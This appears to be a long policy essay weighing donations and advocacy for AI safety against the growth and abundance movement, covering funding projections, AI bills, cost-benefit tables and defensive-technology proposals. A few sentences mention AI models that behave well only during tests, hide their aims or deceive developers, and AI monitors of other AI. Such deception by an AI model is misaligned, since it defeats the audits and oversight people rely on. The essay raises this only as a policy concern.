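A common rule of thumb is that each doubling of a field's funding does about the same amount of good, so an extra dollar does half as much good once the field's funding has doubled. If abundance advocacy gets $50 million a year, another million raises its budget by 2%. The same million raises the AI safety budget by about 0.05%. Under this rule, a donor should choose safety only if 1% more money for safety would do at least 37 times as much good as 1% more for abundance. In 2025 the threshold would have been about 11 times. If abundance groups get $300 million a year, the 37 falls to about 6.

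Many people who worry about AI would readily accept a factor of 37. The rule is also crude, since it compares AI safety funding, which goes to research, with growth policy funding, which goes mostly to lobbying and policy papers. Taxpayers already fund most of the research that progress advocates care about. But a donor can no longer choose AI safety just because nobody else funds it.

### The money from the stock-market listings

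Much more money may be coming. In *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026), Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at Collison's company, Stripe, added up what three groups might give away.

| Source | Philanthropic assets |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI | $220 billion |
| Anthropic's seven founders, who have pledged 80% of their wealth | $90 billion |
| Anthropic's employees | $60 billion |

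If these donors gave away 10% of the $370 billion each year, they would give $37 billion a year. If the companies' valuations doubled and the donors gave 15%, they would give roughly $100 billion a year. Breakthrough Journal understates the estimate by describing it as up to $100 billion of new capital from the listings of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX. Ransohoff's $100 billion is a yearly figure, and she left out SpaceX and OpenAI's employees, as The Business Times' *US blockbuster IPOs are creating new millionaires* points out.

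Anthropic listed in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, well above the $900 billion Ransohoff had assumed. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* puts the founders' pledge at $112 billion at that valuation. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion, into a public benefit fund. But many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the historian Benjamin Soskis told KSL that few technology executives have "managed to empty the safe". In *How the AI mega-IPOs could reshape philanthropy*, published by Spear's, one philanthropy consultant said he wasn't yet seeing hard evidence of billions going to big problems.

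AI safety will probably get a good share of the new money, though far from all of it. Spear's reports that more than 60 current and former Anthropic employees have signed a pledge run by Giving What We Can, an effective altruist group that divides its giving between global health, animal welfare and risks to humanity. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, expects Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told him the new money could reach about $40 billion a year, though TNW, a technology news site, notes that this is essentially Ransohoff's model "restated by its largest expected beneficiary". The OpenAI Foundation has barely started. Manifund expects the foundation to give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, about 0.1% of its stake, and by November the foundation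 hadn't published a list of those grants.

Nobody seems to have estimated how much will go to the progress movement. According to Breakthrough Journal, many of the new donors are predisposed towards it. The movement's budget is so small that it wouldn't need many of them to grow substantially. One per cent of $37 billion would be $370 million a year, several times what it gets now, so it might not stay neglected for long either.

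*AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) estimates how much philanthropic money would reach AI safety. In its main scenario, annual funding rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, but the field can responsibly use only $0.92 billion that year, and its capacity doesn't catch up with funding until 2033. The model already looks out of date, because by Manifund's count funders are giving twice that $0.92 billion in 2026. Either the field can grow faster than Chuzeville assumed, or funders are now giving money faster than the field can use it well.

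A donor who expects the wave of funding has a reason to give early, because by the same rule of thumb, a dollar given when the field has $6.84 billion a year does about a quarter as much good as one given now. Coefficient Giving also argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years.

### Is AI safety short of money or people?

In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (March 2026), Berger wrote that by early 2025 technical safety research was short of funding and talent, whereas it had once been short of useful ideas. By September 2026, Coefficient said that its own staff time was the main limit on its impact and that the field had more promising projects than people to work on them.

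*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient recruitment post from May 2026, says a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that without one the money would usually sit in an account for another year. The new grantmaker therefore adds much less than $30 million in value. If a year's delay reduced the money's value by a fifth, hiring one would be worth about $6 million. That is still a very high return on one salary, and someone who thinks powerful AI is only a few years away would estimate it to be higher.

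The writer Scott Alexander was unconvinced. In the comments, he named five safety organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and asked why they still needed money if Coefficient had so much. The reply was that some wanted to depend less on a single funder, some had good uses for the money but not good enough to fund, and others were waiting for someone to have time to look at them. These reasons explain the gap quite well, but they also imply that good groups can still use money from other donors.

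Small projects can run short of money. Manifund describes a round by grantmaking.ai, a new funding initiative, in which reviewers endorsed 91 of 581 applications but had only $1 million, enough for 33 projects. At the same average size, the rest of the endorsed projects would have cost less than $2 million. Some may have found money elsewhere, but a donor with $30,000 who is willing to read applications can evidently still fund a project that the largest funder isn't funding.

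The scarcest people seem to be founders. Berger writes that many of Coefficient Giving's best grants became possible only after it recruited someone to start the organisation. In September it launched a call for founders, described in its *Project Tailwind*, with funding from $200,000 to more than $200 million. In 2021, Whitaker suspected that the progress movement attracted more entrepreneurs than effective altruism did. If he was right, losing founders may hurt the movement most, but they may also be the people AI safety needs most.

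### What safety advocates have won and lost

The two movements' skills overlap most in policy, where safety advocates have done better in the states than in Washington. California's governor vetoed a strict bill, SB 1047, in 2024 but signed a milder one, SB 53, the following year. SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act is similar. Illinois's SB 315, which passed in 2026, also requires outside auditors to check whether a company follows its own safety plan.

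At the federal level, advocates have mostly succeeded in blocking proposals. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to attach similar limits to a defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). That December, President Trump issued an executive order telling the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that this effort had stalled in the courts by June.

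The most ambitious federal proposal is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026. It would require developers that build the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. Each violation could bring a fine of up to $1 million a day. The auditors would also judge whether a company's plan was good enough, which goes further than the Illinois law. In exchange, the act would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI.

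Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes how this divided safety advocates. Supporters thought the bill would start building the federal capacity that AI regulation needs, and that a better bill might take too long to arrive. But several safety groups opposed it, and one told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Transformer also reported that House Democrats were reluctant to give Republicans a win before the midterm elections.

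The sponsors later split the draft into 11 bills (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The House Science Committee approved the ones it was responsible for, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules are in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again.

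Democrats will control both chambers of that Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. But incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a special AI panel to protect their committees' jurisdiction. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress.

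Advocates have had some success with the executive branch. In June, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary scheme for the government to test leading models. In the same week, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind urged Congress to require screening of synthetic DNA orders, a safeguard that biosecurity experts rate highly. Zvi notes that the United States had a national policy on such screening by late November.

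The AI safety movement has three state laws, a voluntary testing scheme and no major federal statute. We can't tell from this record how much difference the laws made, and the same is true of the growth campaigners' longer list of bills. A company that already publishes a safety plan may not behave very differently once a state requires one.

### What progress advocates would bring

Caleb Watney is the clearest case of someone bringing progress-movement skills to AI policy. He co-founded the Institute for Progress and managed its work on metascience, skilled immigration and AI. In July 2026 he joined Coefficient Giving to oversee both its American AI policy work and its Abundance and Growth Fund, according to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026). Coefficient says the institute has an "incredible track record" of changing policy.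 As an early funder, Coefficient has a reason to praise the institute, but it also trusted Watney with a portfolio it considers urgent.

People like Watney know how to turn a general aim into text a committee can vote on. They often have contacts in both parties, which would help a bill like the Great American AI Act, since House Democrats signalled strong opposition to it and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical. Technologists may also listen more readily to someone who has spent years arguing for faster drug approvals than to someone they consider an opponent of technology.

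But being on good terms with technologists doesn't mean agreeing with safety advocates. Dean Ball, who wrote Trump's AI Action Plan, works at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank in the abundance movement. He called the June testing order "a mistake" that was preparing the way for licensing, but he also saw it as a fairly major win for people in the administration who worry about safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a large safety funder, now consults the foundation and other outside groups on controversial grants, so some funders evidently value advice from people who disagree with them.

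Most progress advocates would also lack technical knowledge. Someone who has spent ten years on environmental permits can learn in a week what an AI audit is, but probably can't tell whether a particular audit would catch a model that behaves well only during tests. Progress advocates wouldn't bring many voters either. Breakthrough Journal admits that the abundance movement has yet to build much of a public following outside housing, where YIMBY ("yes in my back yard") campaigners have done best. On AI, the public may be behind the safety side.

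### Data centres and lost allies

Switching to AI safety has drawbacks even for an advocate who learns quickly. If an expert on research budgets leaves, she will miss the next budget fight, and her contacts on the appropriations committee may not be able to help her on AI. Her old allies may be a bigger problem, because libertarians who worked with her on zoning may oppose AI rules, and some progressives who liked her housing campaign may distrust anyone whose funders made their money in technology.

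Abundance advocates are already having this argument. The New Republic complains that much of the movement's money comes from people with close ties to Silicon Valley, including Collison, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and John Arnold, who sits on Meta's board. It adds that Inclusive Abundance, the movement's main organising group, treats AI as one of five core policy areas. Breakthrough Journal replies that billionaires fund most non-profit coalitions, including the critics' own side, and that the movement shouldn't apologise for being aligned with the interests of capital.

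The funding ties prove little about whether the policies are good, but The New Republic has a stronger point about procedure. Abundance advocates want fewer lawsuits, public hearings and local vetoes, because these stop cities from building homes and power lines. People are using the same tools to block data centres near their homes. In Memphis, Elon Musk's xAI ran a data centre before going through the permitting process, and local residents breathed the fumes from its gas turbines. An advocate can support quick permits for apartments and strict ones for gas turbines, but that position takes more explaining than "let people build".

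Local opposition is growing. The New Republic lists pauses on new data centres in parts of Maryland, Missouri, Georgia and Indiana. In 2025 Democrats also won two statewide seats on Georgia's Public Service Commission amid anger about data centres' effect on electricity prices. National opinion is less clear. In one poll the magazine cites, 37% supported data centres and 28% opposed them, but Transformer reports that support for building them was 26% among Americans, the lowest of 15 large economies. Many voters said in the November 2026 exit poll that the subject influenced their choice, so this opposition would worry anyone trying to build a popular movement around construction.

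The opponents of data centres in The New Republic's account are concerned about electricity bills, water and air pollution, and a company could deal with all three without making its models any safer. A safety campaigner who joins them might win a delay, then lose her allies once the company agreed to pay for its own electricity.

Alliances also shift from issue to issue. Unions were among the groups that rejected the Great American AI Act, yet they helped to defeat restrictions on data centres in four states. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's legislature, also co-sponsored a one-year moratorium on new data centres there. A progress group that worked with him on safety rules would have opposed him on the moratorium.

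Transformer describes two rival networks of super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on American elections). Leading the Future wants faster AI with few restrictions, while Public First, which Anthropic backs, supports safety rules. If a think tank takes a prominent position on AI, one of these networks may treat it as an enemy, whatever its views on housing. That is a serious risk for a small group whose main asset is that both parties will talk to it.

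### Collison's case against a single ranking

Collison has a more general objection to everyone moving to the same cause. In a conversation with Crawford a few years ago, he compared effective altruism to a new kind of metal detector, very good at finding some metals that others miss. He thought it would be good for 5 or 10% of people to think like effective altruists, but he didn't want everyone to. David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* turned out to be very valuable, but Collison couldn't see how writing it would have scored well in an effective altruist's calculation.

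He also said he worried four or five times as much about too little progress as about too much. He granted that existential risks are different, but suspected society could handle most of them without redirecting "vast swathes" of its effort.

This is a good argument against everyone working on AI safety, but it is less useful to someone choosing a job, who still has to guess which approach too few people are using. It also doesn't count against more safety work at today's scale, since $1.85 billion is about 0.006% of American GDP. It may be most persuasive within AI safety. When one organisation supplies more than half the money, the field tends to neglect the projects that organisation overlooks, and a donor who ranks projects differently can find some of them.

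### A worked comparison

Suppose an advocate can spend $1 million on either of two campaigns. The numbers are invented, except for the values of research and of lives, which Jones, Summers and American agencies use.

The first campaign is for an extra $1 billion of research funding, and it raises the chance of getting it by one percentage point. On average, that adds $10 million of research funding. At a return of $5 per dollar, this produces $50 million of benefits, or $40 million after subtracting the cost of the research.

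The second campaign is for a law requiring safety audits, and again it raises the chance of success by one point. Suppose the risk that AI kills everyone is 1%, and the law would remove a hundredth of that risk. The lives of all Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion at $10 million each, so the campaign is worth:

$3.4 quadrillion × 1% × 1% × 1% = $3.4 billion

That is 85 times as much as the research campaign, without counting foreigners or future generations. The table changes the inputs.

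| Change | Research campaign | Safety campaign |
|---|---|---|
| None | $40 million | $3.4 billion |
| Research returns $14 per dollar | $130 million | $3.4 billion |
| AI risk is 0.38%, the superforecasters' figure | $40 million | $1.3 billion |
| Safety campaign raises the chance of a law by only 0.1 points | $40 million | $340 million |
| Law removes 0.01% of the risk | $40 million | $34 million |
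| Risk is 0.38%, the campaign adds 0.1 points and the law removes 0.1% of the risk | $40 million | $13 million |
| Law increases the risk by 0.1% of its original level | $40 million | −$340 million |

Disagreement about the size of the risk isn't enough alone to reverse the ranking, because the risk would have to be about one in 8,500, more than 30 times lower than even the superforecasters' median. Short timelines don't help the case for the research campaign either, because the research wouldn't cover its cost if only a tenth of its benefits survived the arrival of powerful AI.

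Changing the estimate of how much risk the law removes is the easiest way to reverse the ranking. The research campaign ranks higher if the law removes less than about 1/8,500 of the risk, and such a law is easy to imagine. Companies might already do what it requires, or the danger might come from a foreign laboratory or a model whose dangers auditors can't detect. A law could also do harm by replacing stronger state rules with weaker federal ones, as some safety groups feared the Great American AI Act would. Nobody has measured any of these effects, whereas economists have at least tried to measure the return on research.

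The less an AI law reduces the risk, the more an advocate's own skills should affect which cause she works on. If the law removes a hundredth of the risk, she should stay in science policy only if she is more than 85 times as good at winning research funding as at winning AI laws. If it removes a thousandth, being nine times as good is enough. Someone with 15 years of contacts in science policy could plausibly be nine times as effective there as in her first year working on AI.

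## Can one agenda serve both aims?

An advocate torn between growth and safety could look for work that serves both. Jason Crawford thinks there is plenty of it, because he sees safety as one of the ways technology improves, along with speed, cost and power. In a passage that Berger and Oehlsen quote, he reasons that a safer technology is better, other things being equal, so making it safer is progress. Pressure valves on steam engines and antiseptics in surgery are examples. A century ago, companies sold new drugs after little or no testing. Today's long trials delay every drug and make it more expensive, but Crawford counts better testing as part of medical progress.

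That definition seems right, but it doesn't settle how much safety is worth having. Crawford accepts that safety can reduce speed or raise costs. He also thinks societies can get the balance wrong in both directions at once, with too much airport screening and too little protection against laboratory leaks. He would like the US drug regulator to make it easier to develop medicines, so he evidently thinks even one of his own examples has gone too far.

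### How safety can help growth

Berger and Oehlsen add that safety makes other progress possible, since a bad enough pandemic or a loss of control over AI would stop research along with everything else. This is true, but it is the usual argument for preventing catastrophes, and it gives growth advocates no new reason to think that their own work would prevent one.

Their next argument is about public opinion. Berger and Oehlsen say the backlash to the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania kept any new nuclear plant from opening for 30 years. This is an overstatement, because utilities went on to finish dozens of reactors already under construction, and they had begun cancelling orders before the accident as costs rose and demand for electricity slowed. Still, the accident made a struggling industry's position much worse, and the disasters at Chernobyl and Fukushima had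 similar effects elsewhere. An AI company that wants to move fast therefore has a selfish reason to prevent accidents. But its rivals would share the damage to the industry's reputation, so it will probably do less to prevent accidents than the whole industry would want.

Nuclear power is also an awkward example for safety campaigners. In her exchange with Crawford, Collier says America's overregulation of it was a terrible mistake that grew partly out of reasonable fears about nuclear weapons and fallout. She worries that people who warn about AI could cause a similar mistake, because they can't control how strongly the public reacts.

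Safer products can also be more useful. Hardly anyone would ride in a self-driving car that often crashed. In AI, Paul Christiano and other safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The method later helped make ChatGPT good enough to sell. Companies will pay for this kind of safety without any campaign, but customers are much less likely to notice, or pay to remove, a flaw that shows up only when a model is powerful enough to deceive its developers. Advocates are needed most for safety work that companies have little commercial reason to fund.

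### What companies leave undone

Berger and Oehlsen judge both causes by whether companies and governments have good enough reasons to do the work themselves. A company can't charge the whole world for making a catastrophe less likely, just as it can't charge everyone who benefits from basic research. Some employees of AI companies also say they would rather go more slowly but feel trapped in the race, which is the prisoner's dilemma that Jones described.

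Security against theft, for example, takes time that researchers could spend improving models. Berger and Oehlsen cite a warning from Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that leading companies were years away from being able to stop the most capable state hackers. These companies expected to build extremely capable systems before then. Berger and Oehlsen think AI will probably turn out very well, but put most of their AI money into preventing the worst outcomes, which the market neglects.

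Their organisation also tries to offset the dangers of its growth work. Its metascience grants could speed up biology in general, including discoveries that someone might use to engineer a pandemic. It therefore devotes about 20% of its metascience portfolio to work that should help biosecurity, though not necessarily the best biosecurity work available. Berger and Oehlsen believe this is enough to make the whole portfolio reduce biological risk.

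Spending a fifth of the money on protection lowers the overall risk only if each of those dollars lowers it by more than four times as much as the average dollar in the rest raises it. This is plausible, since most work on how to run science has little to do with pathogens, but the rule's proponents give no estimate. An organisation can follow the rule without first settling how dangerous biology is, because if the danger is twice as great as expected, the harm and the protection should both roughly double.

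### Defences before dangers

Differential technology development goes further than offsetting by speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that the defences arrive first. Suppose a dangerous technology is ten years away and the defence against it is twelve. The table shows what happens if some or all of the work goes 10% faster.

| What goes faster | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Years without a defence |
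|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 10 | Year 12 | 2 |
| Everything | Year 9.1 | Year 10.9 | 1.8 |
| Only the defence | Year 10 | Year 10.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the danger | Year 9.1 | Year 12 | 2.9 |

Speeding up everything shortens the dangerous period slightly, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument about state risk implies, but speeding up only defence more than halves it and should cost less.

Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of differential development because he doubted that bans could stop a technology for good. According to Collier, he thought people might need to build artificial general intelligence sooner to protect themselves from self-replicating nanotechnology. Crawford doubts that anyone can reliably identify dangerous technologies in advance, and he cites Bostrom's view as an example of the difficulty. He also hears many more people recommend differential development in general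 than work out what it would mean in a particular field. Without that detail, he says, it easily turns into a call to slow the whole field down.

In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the idea a more optimistic name, "defensive acceleration" or d/acc, and applied it to protection against disease, cyberattacks and misinformation. He prefers defences that don't require anyone to hold much central power. Berger and Oehlsen quote his complaint that the pursuit of profit leads to too much effort on some technologies and too little on others, so people have to choose the direction deliberately.

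Research on far-UVC light, which can kill germs in the air of an occupied room, is a good example of work that can serve both aims. Collier's friends in effective altruism wanted to fund it as a defence against engineered pandemics. She told them that progress advocates might be interested because ordinary respiratory diseases cause so many lost working days, and about two days later Crawford tweeted the same argument. The two camps could support the same study without agreeing on how likely an engineered pandemic is.

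### When knowledge can't be separated

The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen doubts that defences will always be possible. In the early 20th century, physicists worked out quantum mechanics, which led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also helped make nuclear weapons possible. In a passage that Berger and Oehlsen quote, he argues that nobody could have had the benefits without the dangers, because a deep enough understanding of nature is useful for both.

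In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) thinks science will probably find "recipes for ruin" eventually, meaning cheap and simple instructions that would let an ordinary person or small group do catastrophic damage. He thinks superintelligent AI would make this happen sooner. Some of these recipes might be "dominant", meaning that no defence would work against them. If so, the only protection would be to stop developing the branch of science that leads to them.

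This is a problem for AI alignment as well as for growth. Making models follow instructions would not be enough, because a perfectly obedient AI could still give a murderous user one of these recipes. Nielsen therefore thinks control of the AI matters less than how much power it gives to whoever directs it.

He admits that his belief in such recipes rests largely on an intuition that people from other fields often don't share. The belief is also hard to test, because anyone who knew a recipe would be wise not to publish it, and a danger that people can already describe in detail doesn't take superhuman intelligence to discover. His argument is a good reason to doubt that differential development can deal with every threat, but not to give up on it where defences are known to work.

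Nielsen's answer is "coceleration", which means speeding up safety along with technology. He points out that people have become much less violent over the past few centuries even as their weapons improved, because institutions also got better at supplying safety. He wants to know when societies supply too little safety, and how to fix that without causing stagnation. Progress advocates should find these questions familiar, since people in metascience ask similar ones about research.

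### The Launch Sequence

The Institute for Progress (IFP) has tried to turn these ideas into projects. IFP's *The Launch Sequence* (2025) began as 16 proposals for projects that would prepare America for advanced AI but that companies won't build quickly enough. Nine were meant to speed up science and seven to strengthen security. IFP criticises AI safety researchers for relying too much on top-down control, such as licences for large training runs. It wants more defences that would still work once dangerous AI abilities had spread widely.

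*The Great Refactor* (IFP, 2025), one of the most detailed proposals, calls for a temporary non-profit to spend $100 million over five years translating 100 million lines of widely used free software from the programming languages C and C++ into Rust, a newer language. About 70% of the security flaws in C and C++ programs come from reading or overwriting parts of a computer's memory that the program shouldn't touch, and Rust prevents most of these errors. Rewriting old code used to take years of expert work, but AI can now do much of the translation.

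IFP estimates that this would save about $2 billion. It assumes that attackers exploit 0.5% of flaws, at a cost of $4.8 million each time, and that fixing a flaw costs $3,000. Preventing a flaw would then save about $27,000 on average, so the estimate implies some 74,000 memory flaws in the 100 million lines. The project would roughly pay for itself with only a twentieth as many. But the benefits would depend on companies installing the new versions, which they often do slowly. Attackers would also turn to other methods, such as tricking employees. Log4j, IFP's own example of a neglected program, had a disastrous flaw that wasn't a memory error, so translating it into Rust might not have prevented the flaw.

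A second proposal would use metagenomic sequencing to detect new diseases. This method reads all the genetic material in a sample of sewage, for example, so it can reveal a virus that nobody was looking for. The method depends on machines that can read billions of genetic fragments cheaply. Berger and Oehlsen cite it as an example of general technological progress making a safety measure possible.

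The third is a reform of science funding. In *Using X-Labs to Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs*, Watney proposed that agencies fund whole teams outside universities, at $10 million to $50 million a year for seven years. Such teams could build the large datasets and tools that individual research grants rarely cover.

### What became of the proposals

The funding reform has done best by far. In May 2026 NSF announced that it would put $1.5 billion into "X-Labs" over ten years. IFP says that Watney's proposal inspired the programme, and an article from the Federation of American Scientists also credits him with nudging the government towards it. A bill would extend the model to medical research. According to Rep. Josh Harder's *Harder Unveils Landmark Legislation to Supercharge Medical Breakthroughs at Top Science Agency* (2026), he leads it with Jay Obernolte, the Republican who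 co-sponsored the Great American AI Act.

This is good evidence that a think tank can get an idea adopted, but the programme has hardly begun. R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility, but leaves key questions unanswered* reports that a nine-month planning phase was due to start in December 2026. Teams that pass it will receive $10 million to $50 million a year for two or three years, and some will then get a second round of funding. In the summer, NSF hadn't yet written the criteria for choosing which teams would pass.

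The security proposals have made less visible progress. In January 2026, IFP reported that Herbie Bradley, who wrote the code-translation plan, had won grants to explore founding a non-profit, though this was still far from $100 million. Simon Grimm was expanding pathogen sequencing at the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a disease-monitoring project, and Sella Nevo was working at the research institute RAND on protecting AI models from foreign governments.

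NSF has chosen five topics for X-Labs so far, and none of them is AI safety or security. The first two were scientific instruments and quantum systems. In September, NSF added "Artificial Intelligence for Physical Systems", "From Sequence to Function" and "Computation at the Limit of Physics". If "From Sequence to Function" means working out what genes do from their DNA, it could help people design viruses as well as vaccines.

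So an agenda that was almost evenly balanced between science and security has produced much more for science. Politicians choose which ideas to take up, so it would be unfair to blame IFP. But anyone who combines the two causes runs this risk, because scientists have universities and members of Congress to speak for them, while the people a security project would protect usually don't know they need it.

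### Using research reform for safety

The X-Labs programme could still serve safety. Bradley's plan would cost about $20 million a year, well within the budget of a single X-Lab. If NSF devoted a fifth of the programme to security and pathogen detection, those areas would get about $30 million a year. That is small compared with what philanthropists now spend on AI safety, but it would come from a different source and could support teams that the largest donor has overlooked. Persuading an agency to add a topic to an existing programme should also be easier than persuading Congress to create a new one, and people who work on science policy are unusually well placed to do it.

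These grants would suit some kinds of safety work better than others, because NSF pays X-Labs for reaching milestones. A team can count the lines of code it has translated, or test whether its sensors detect a harmless virus added to sewage. Alignment milestones are harder to write because nobody has a reliable test for whether a very capable model is hiding its aims. For alignment research, an agency might do better to fund good researchers for several years and let them change direction.

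IFP now invites proposals that come closer to the central problems of AI safety. Its list includes AI agents that monitor other AI systems, and methods that would let a company prove its computers run only models that have passed a given test, without revealing the models. It also suggests a non-profit that would collect warning signs of bioterrorism from AI companies and sellers of DNA. Libertarians in the progress movement may dislike that idea, since it would mean sharing information about what customers ask chatbots. Funding could also come from outside government. IFP notes that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI.

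### Where the aims still conflict

Most of these projects add a new tool or defence. Agreement is harder to find on measures that would stop a company from doing something it wants to do.

Licensing is the clearest case. A government could require companies to get approval before training or releasing a powerful model, much as it does for drugs. Crawford fears that a regulator told to ensure systems are "proven safe" would approve very little, and that enforcing licences for AI chips would take a frightening amount of surveillance. Collier replies that competent regulators can be good for an industry, as they have been for aviation. But air safety regulators had a long record of flights and crashes to learn from, while nobody yet knows which tests would show that a much more capable AI model is safe. This uncertainty could equally support Crawford's case against requiring proof or a safety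 campaigner's case against releasing the model.

Crawford would rather rely on independent testing. He compares METR with Underwriters Laboratories, a private body founded in the 1890s whose standards for electrical parts and building materials helped reduce fires. Such testing could satisfy both sides as long as models pass. If a company's best model failed a serious test, the two sides would probably disagree about whether the government should be able to stop its release.

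Liability law looks like a better compromise. If companies had to pay for the harm their models did, they would have a reason to be careful without having to ask permission first. Laws that made employers compensate injured workers led to safer factories. But liability works poorly for the largest disasters. At the usual value of $10 million a life, a disaster that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of harm, and Anthropic's stock-market listing valued the company at $1.5 trillion. A company that can lose only what it owns will take too little care over harms larger than that, and nobody could sue after an extinction. Broad liability could also hurt growth by making companies withdraw useful services such as medical advice.

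Rules can also outlast their purpose. American universities set up ethics boards after researchers had seriously abused their subjects, but Berger and Oehlsen complain that the boards now often delay low-risk studies, including social science surveys, for months. The environmental review law that now holds up clean energy dates from 1970, when air and water pollution were high. People blame officials for approving something harmful but rarely for a good project that never happened, so rules tend to get stricter. AI also changes so fast that a rule could be out of date within a year or two.

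One remedy is to make rules expire unless legislators renew them. Growth advocates should like this, but it would make safety rules more vulnerable, because a well-funded industry would get a regular chance to end a rule just by blocking its renewal. Crawford suggests that any ban on research should be either narrow or temporary. He approves of a voluntary pause in the 1970s, when genetic engineers stopped certain experiments for about eight months while they prepared safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California. But those scientists were a small group who mostly trusted one another, and they weren't competing for a market worth trillions of dollars.

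### Does "both" avoid the question?

One agenda does serve both aims to some extent. Coefficient Giving funds both causes, but it expected to commit at least 25 times as much to AI safety in 2026 as its Abundance and Growth Fund spends in a year. Berger and Oehlsen explain why they lean towards safety within AI, but their reasons don't determine what the funding ratio between the two causes should be.

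Looking for projects that serve both aims doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a mixed project achieves 60% as much for growth as the best pure growth project, and 60% as much for safety as the best pure safety project, at the same cost. If the two pure projects are equally valuable, the mixed one is worth 20% more than either. But if the pure safety project is worth ten times as much as the pure growth project, the mixed one is worth only 6.6 times as much as the growth project, so a donor should fund pure safety.

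In this example, the mixed project is best only if the best safety project is worth between two-thirds and one and a half times as much as the best growth project. If the safety project is worth 85 times as much, as in the earlier comparison of two campaigns, a mixed project would have to achieve nearly 99% of the safety project's benefits for safety to be the better choice. Mixed projects therefore suit people who think the causes are about equally valuable, while those who are confident about which matters more have little reason to compromise.

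A better argument for mixed projects is political. A pathogen detection bill might pass with support from both camps even if neither could pass its own bill, and it would then be worth more than a purer project that never got done. Mixed projects also suit people whose skills and contacts are in growth policy, who might achieve very little on a pure safety campaign.

### Faster AI as the best growth policy

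Some people reject the compromise because they think AI itself is the best growth policy. If AI could soon do most research, speeding it up by a year might be worth more than any likely reform of grants or zoning. James Pethokoukis's *AI acceleration* argues that faster AI progress would also be safer, relying partly on Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument that going faster means less time in danger. It adds that rich and inventive societies can deal with problems as they arise, without foreseeing them, and that slowing AI down may be the biggest risk.

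The argument about time in danger applies to state risk, but not to the transition risk of developing more powerful models. The argument about rich societies is convincing for disasters that a society can survive and learn from, but it doesn't apply to extinction.

Even someone who accepts both arguments has little reason to campaign for faster AI. Companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on it, so one more advocate would hardly make a difference. She could do more by removing obstacles that would keep people from benefiting, such as slow clinical trials. Pethokoukis is also less opposed to safety measures than his title suggests. He presents a list of policies from Aschenbrenner that includes faster construction of data centres and power plants, but also tighter security at AI companies, government oversight and an international agreement to limit the technology's spread.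 Many safety advocates would support at least half of that list.

### Slowing AI down

Others think better defences and testing won't be nearly enough. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look*. Under its plan, the United States and China would agree to a slowdown that each could verify, and companies in several countries would develop AI gradually over about a decade instead of racing through the last stages in a single year. The companies would publish nearly everything except the models, so that outsiders could check their work. The group admits that governments probably won't listen.

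Such a delay could lead to many deaths. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2028 and halve the death rate at once, then under Jones's assumptions each year of waiting would lead to the deaths of about 0.5% of the population. A 12-year delay would therefore have to lower the risk of extinction by about six percentage points to be worthwhile for people alive today. That looks achievable if the risk is 75%, the AI Futures Project's figure for development at full speed. If the risk is 3%, the median estimate among specialists in the 2022 forecasting tournament, even removing all of it wouldn't justify the delay. A longtermist would accept the delay for a much smaller reduction.

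Disagreement about the size of the risk therefore matters much more here than for most of the projects in the Launch Sequence. Someone who puts the risk at 3% and someone who puts it at 75% can both support safer code or disease monitoring, but they can't both support waiting until 2040.

They could still agree to build the tools that a slowdown would need. One of IFP's original proposals is for hardware that lets companies prove what their AI chips are doing. Its stated purpose is to speed up AI adoption by making AI easier to trust, but governments would need something similar to verify an agreement to slow down. Buterin also wants a slowdown to be possible. In January 2025 he suggested relying on liability first and, if that wasn't enough, giving governments the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

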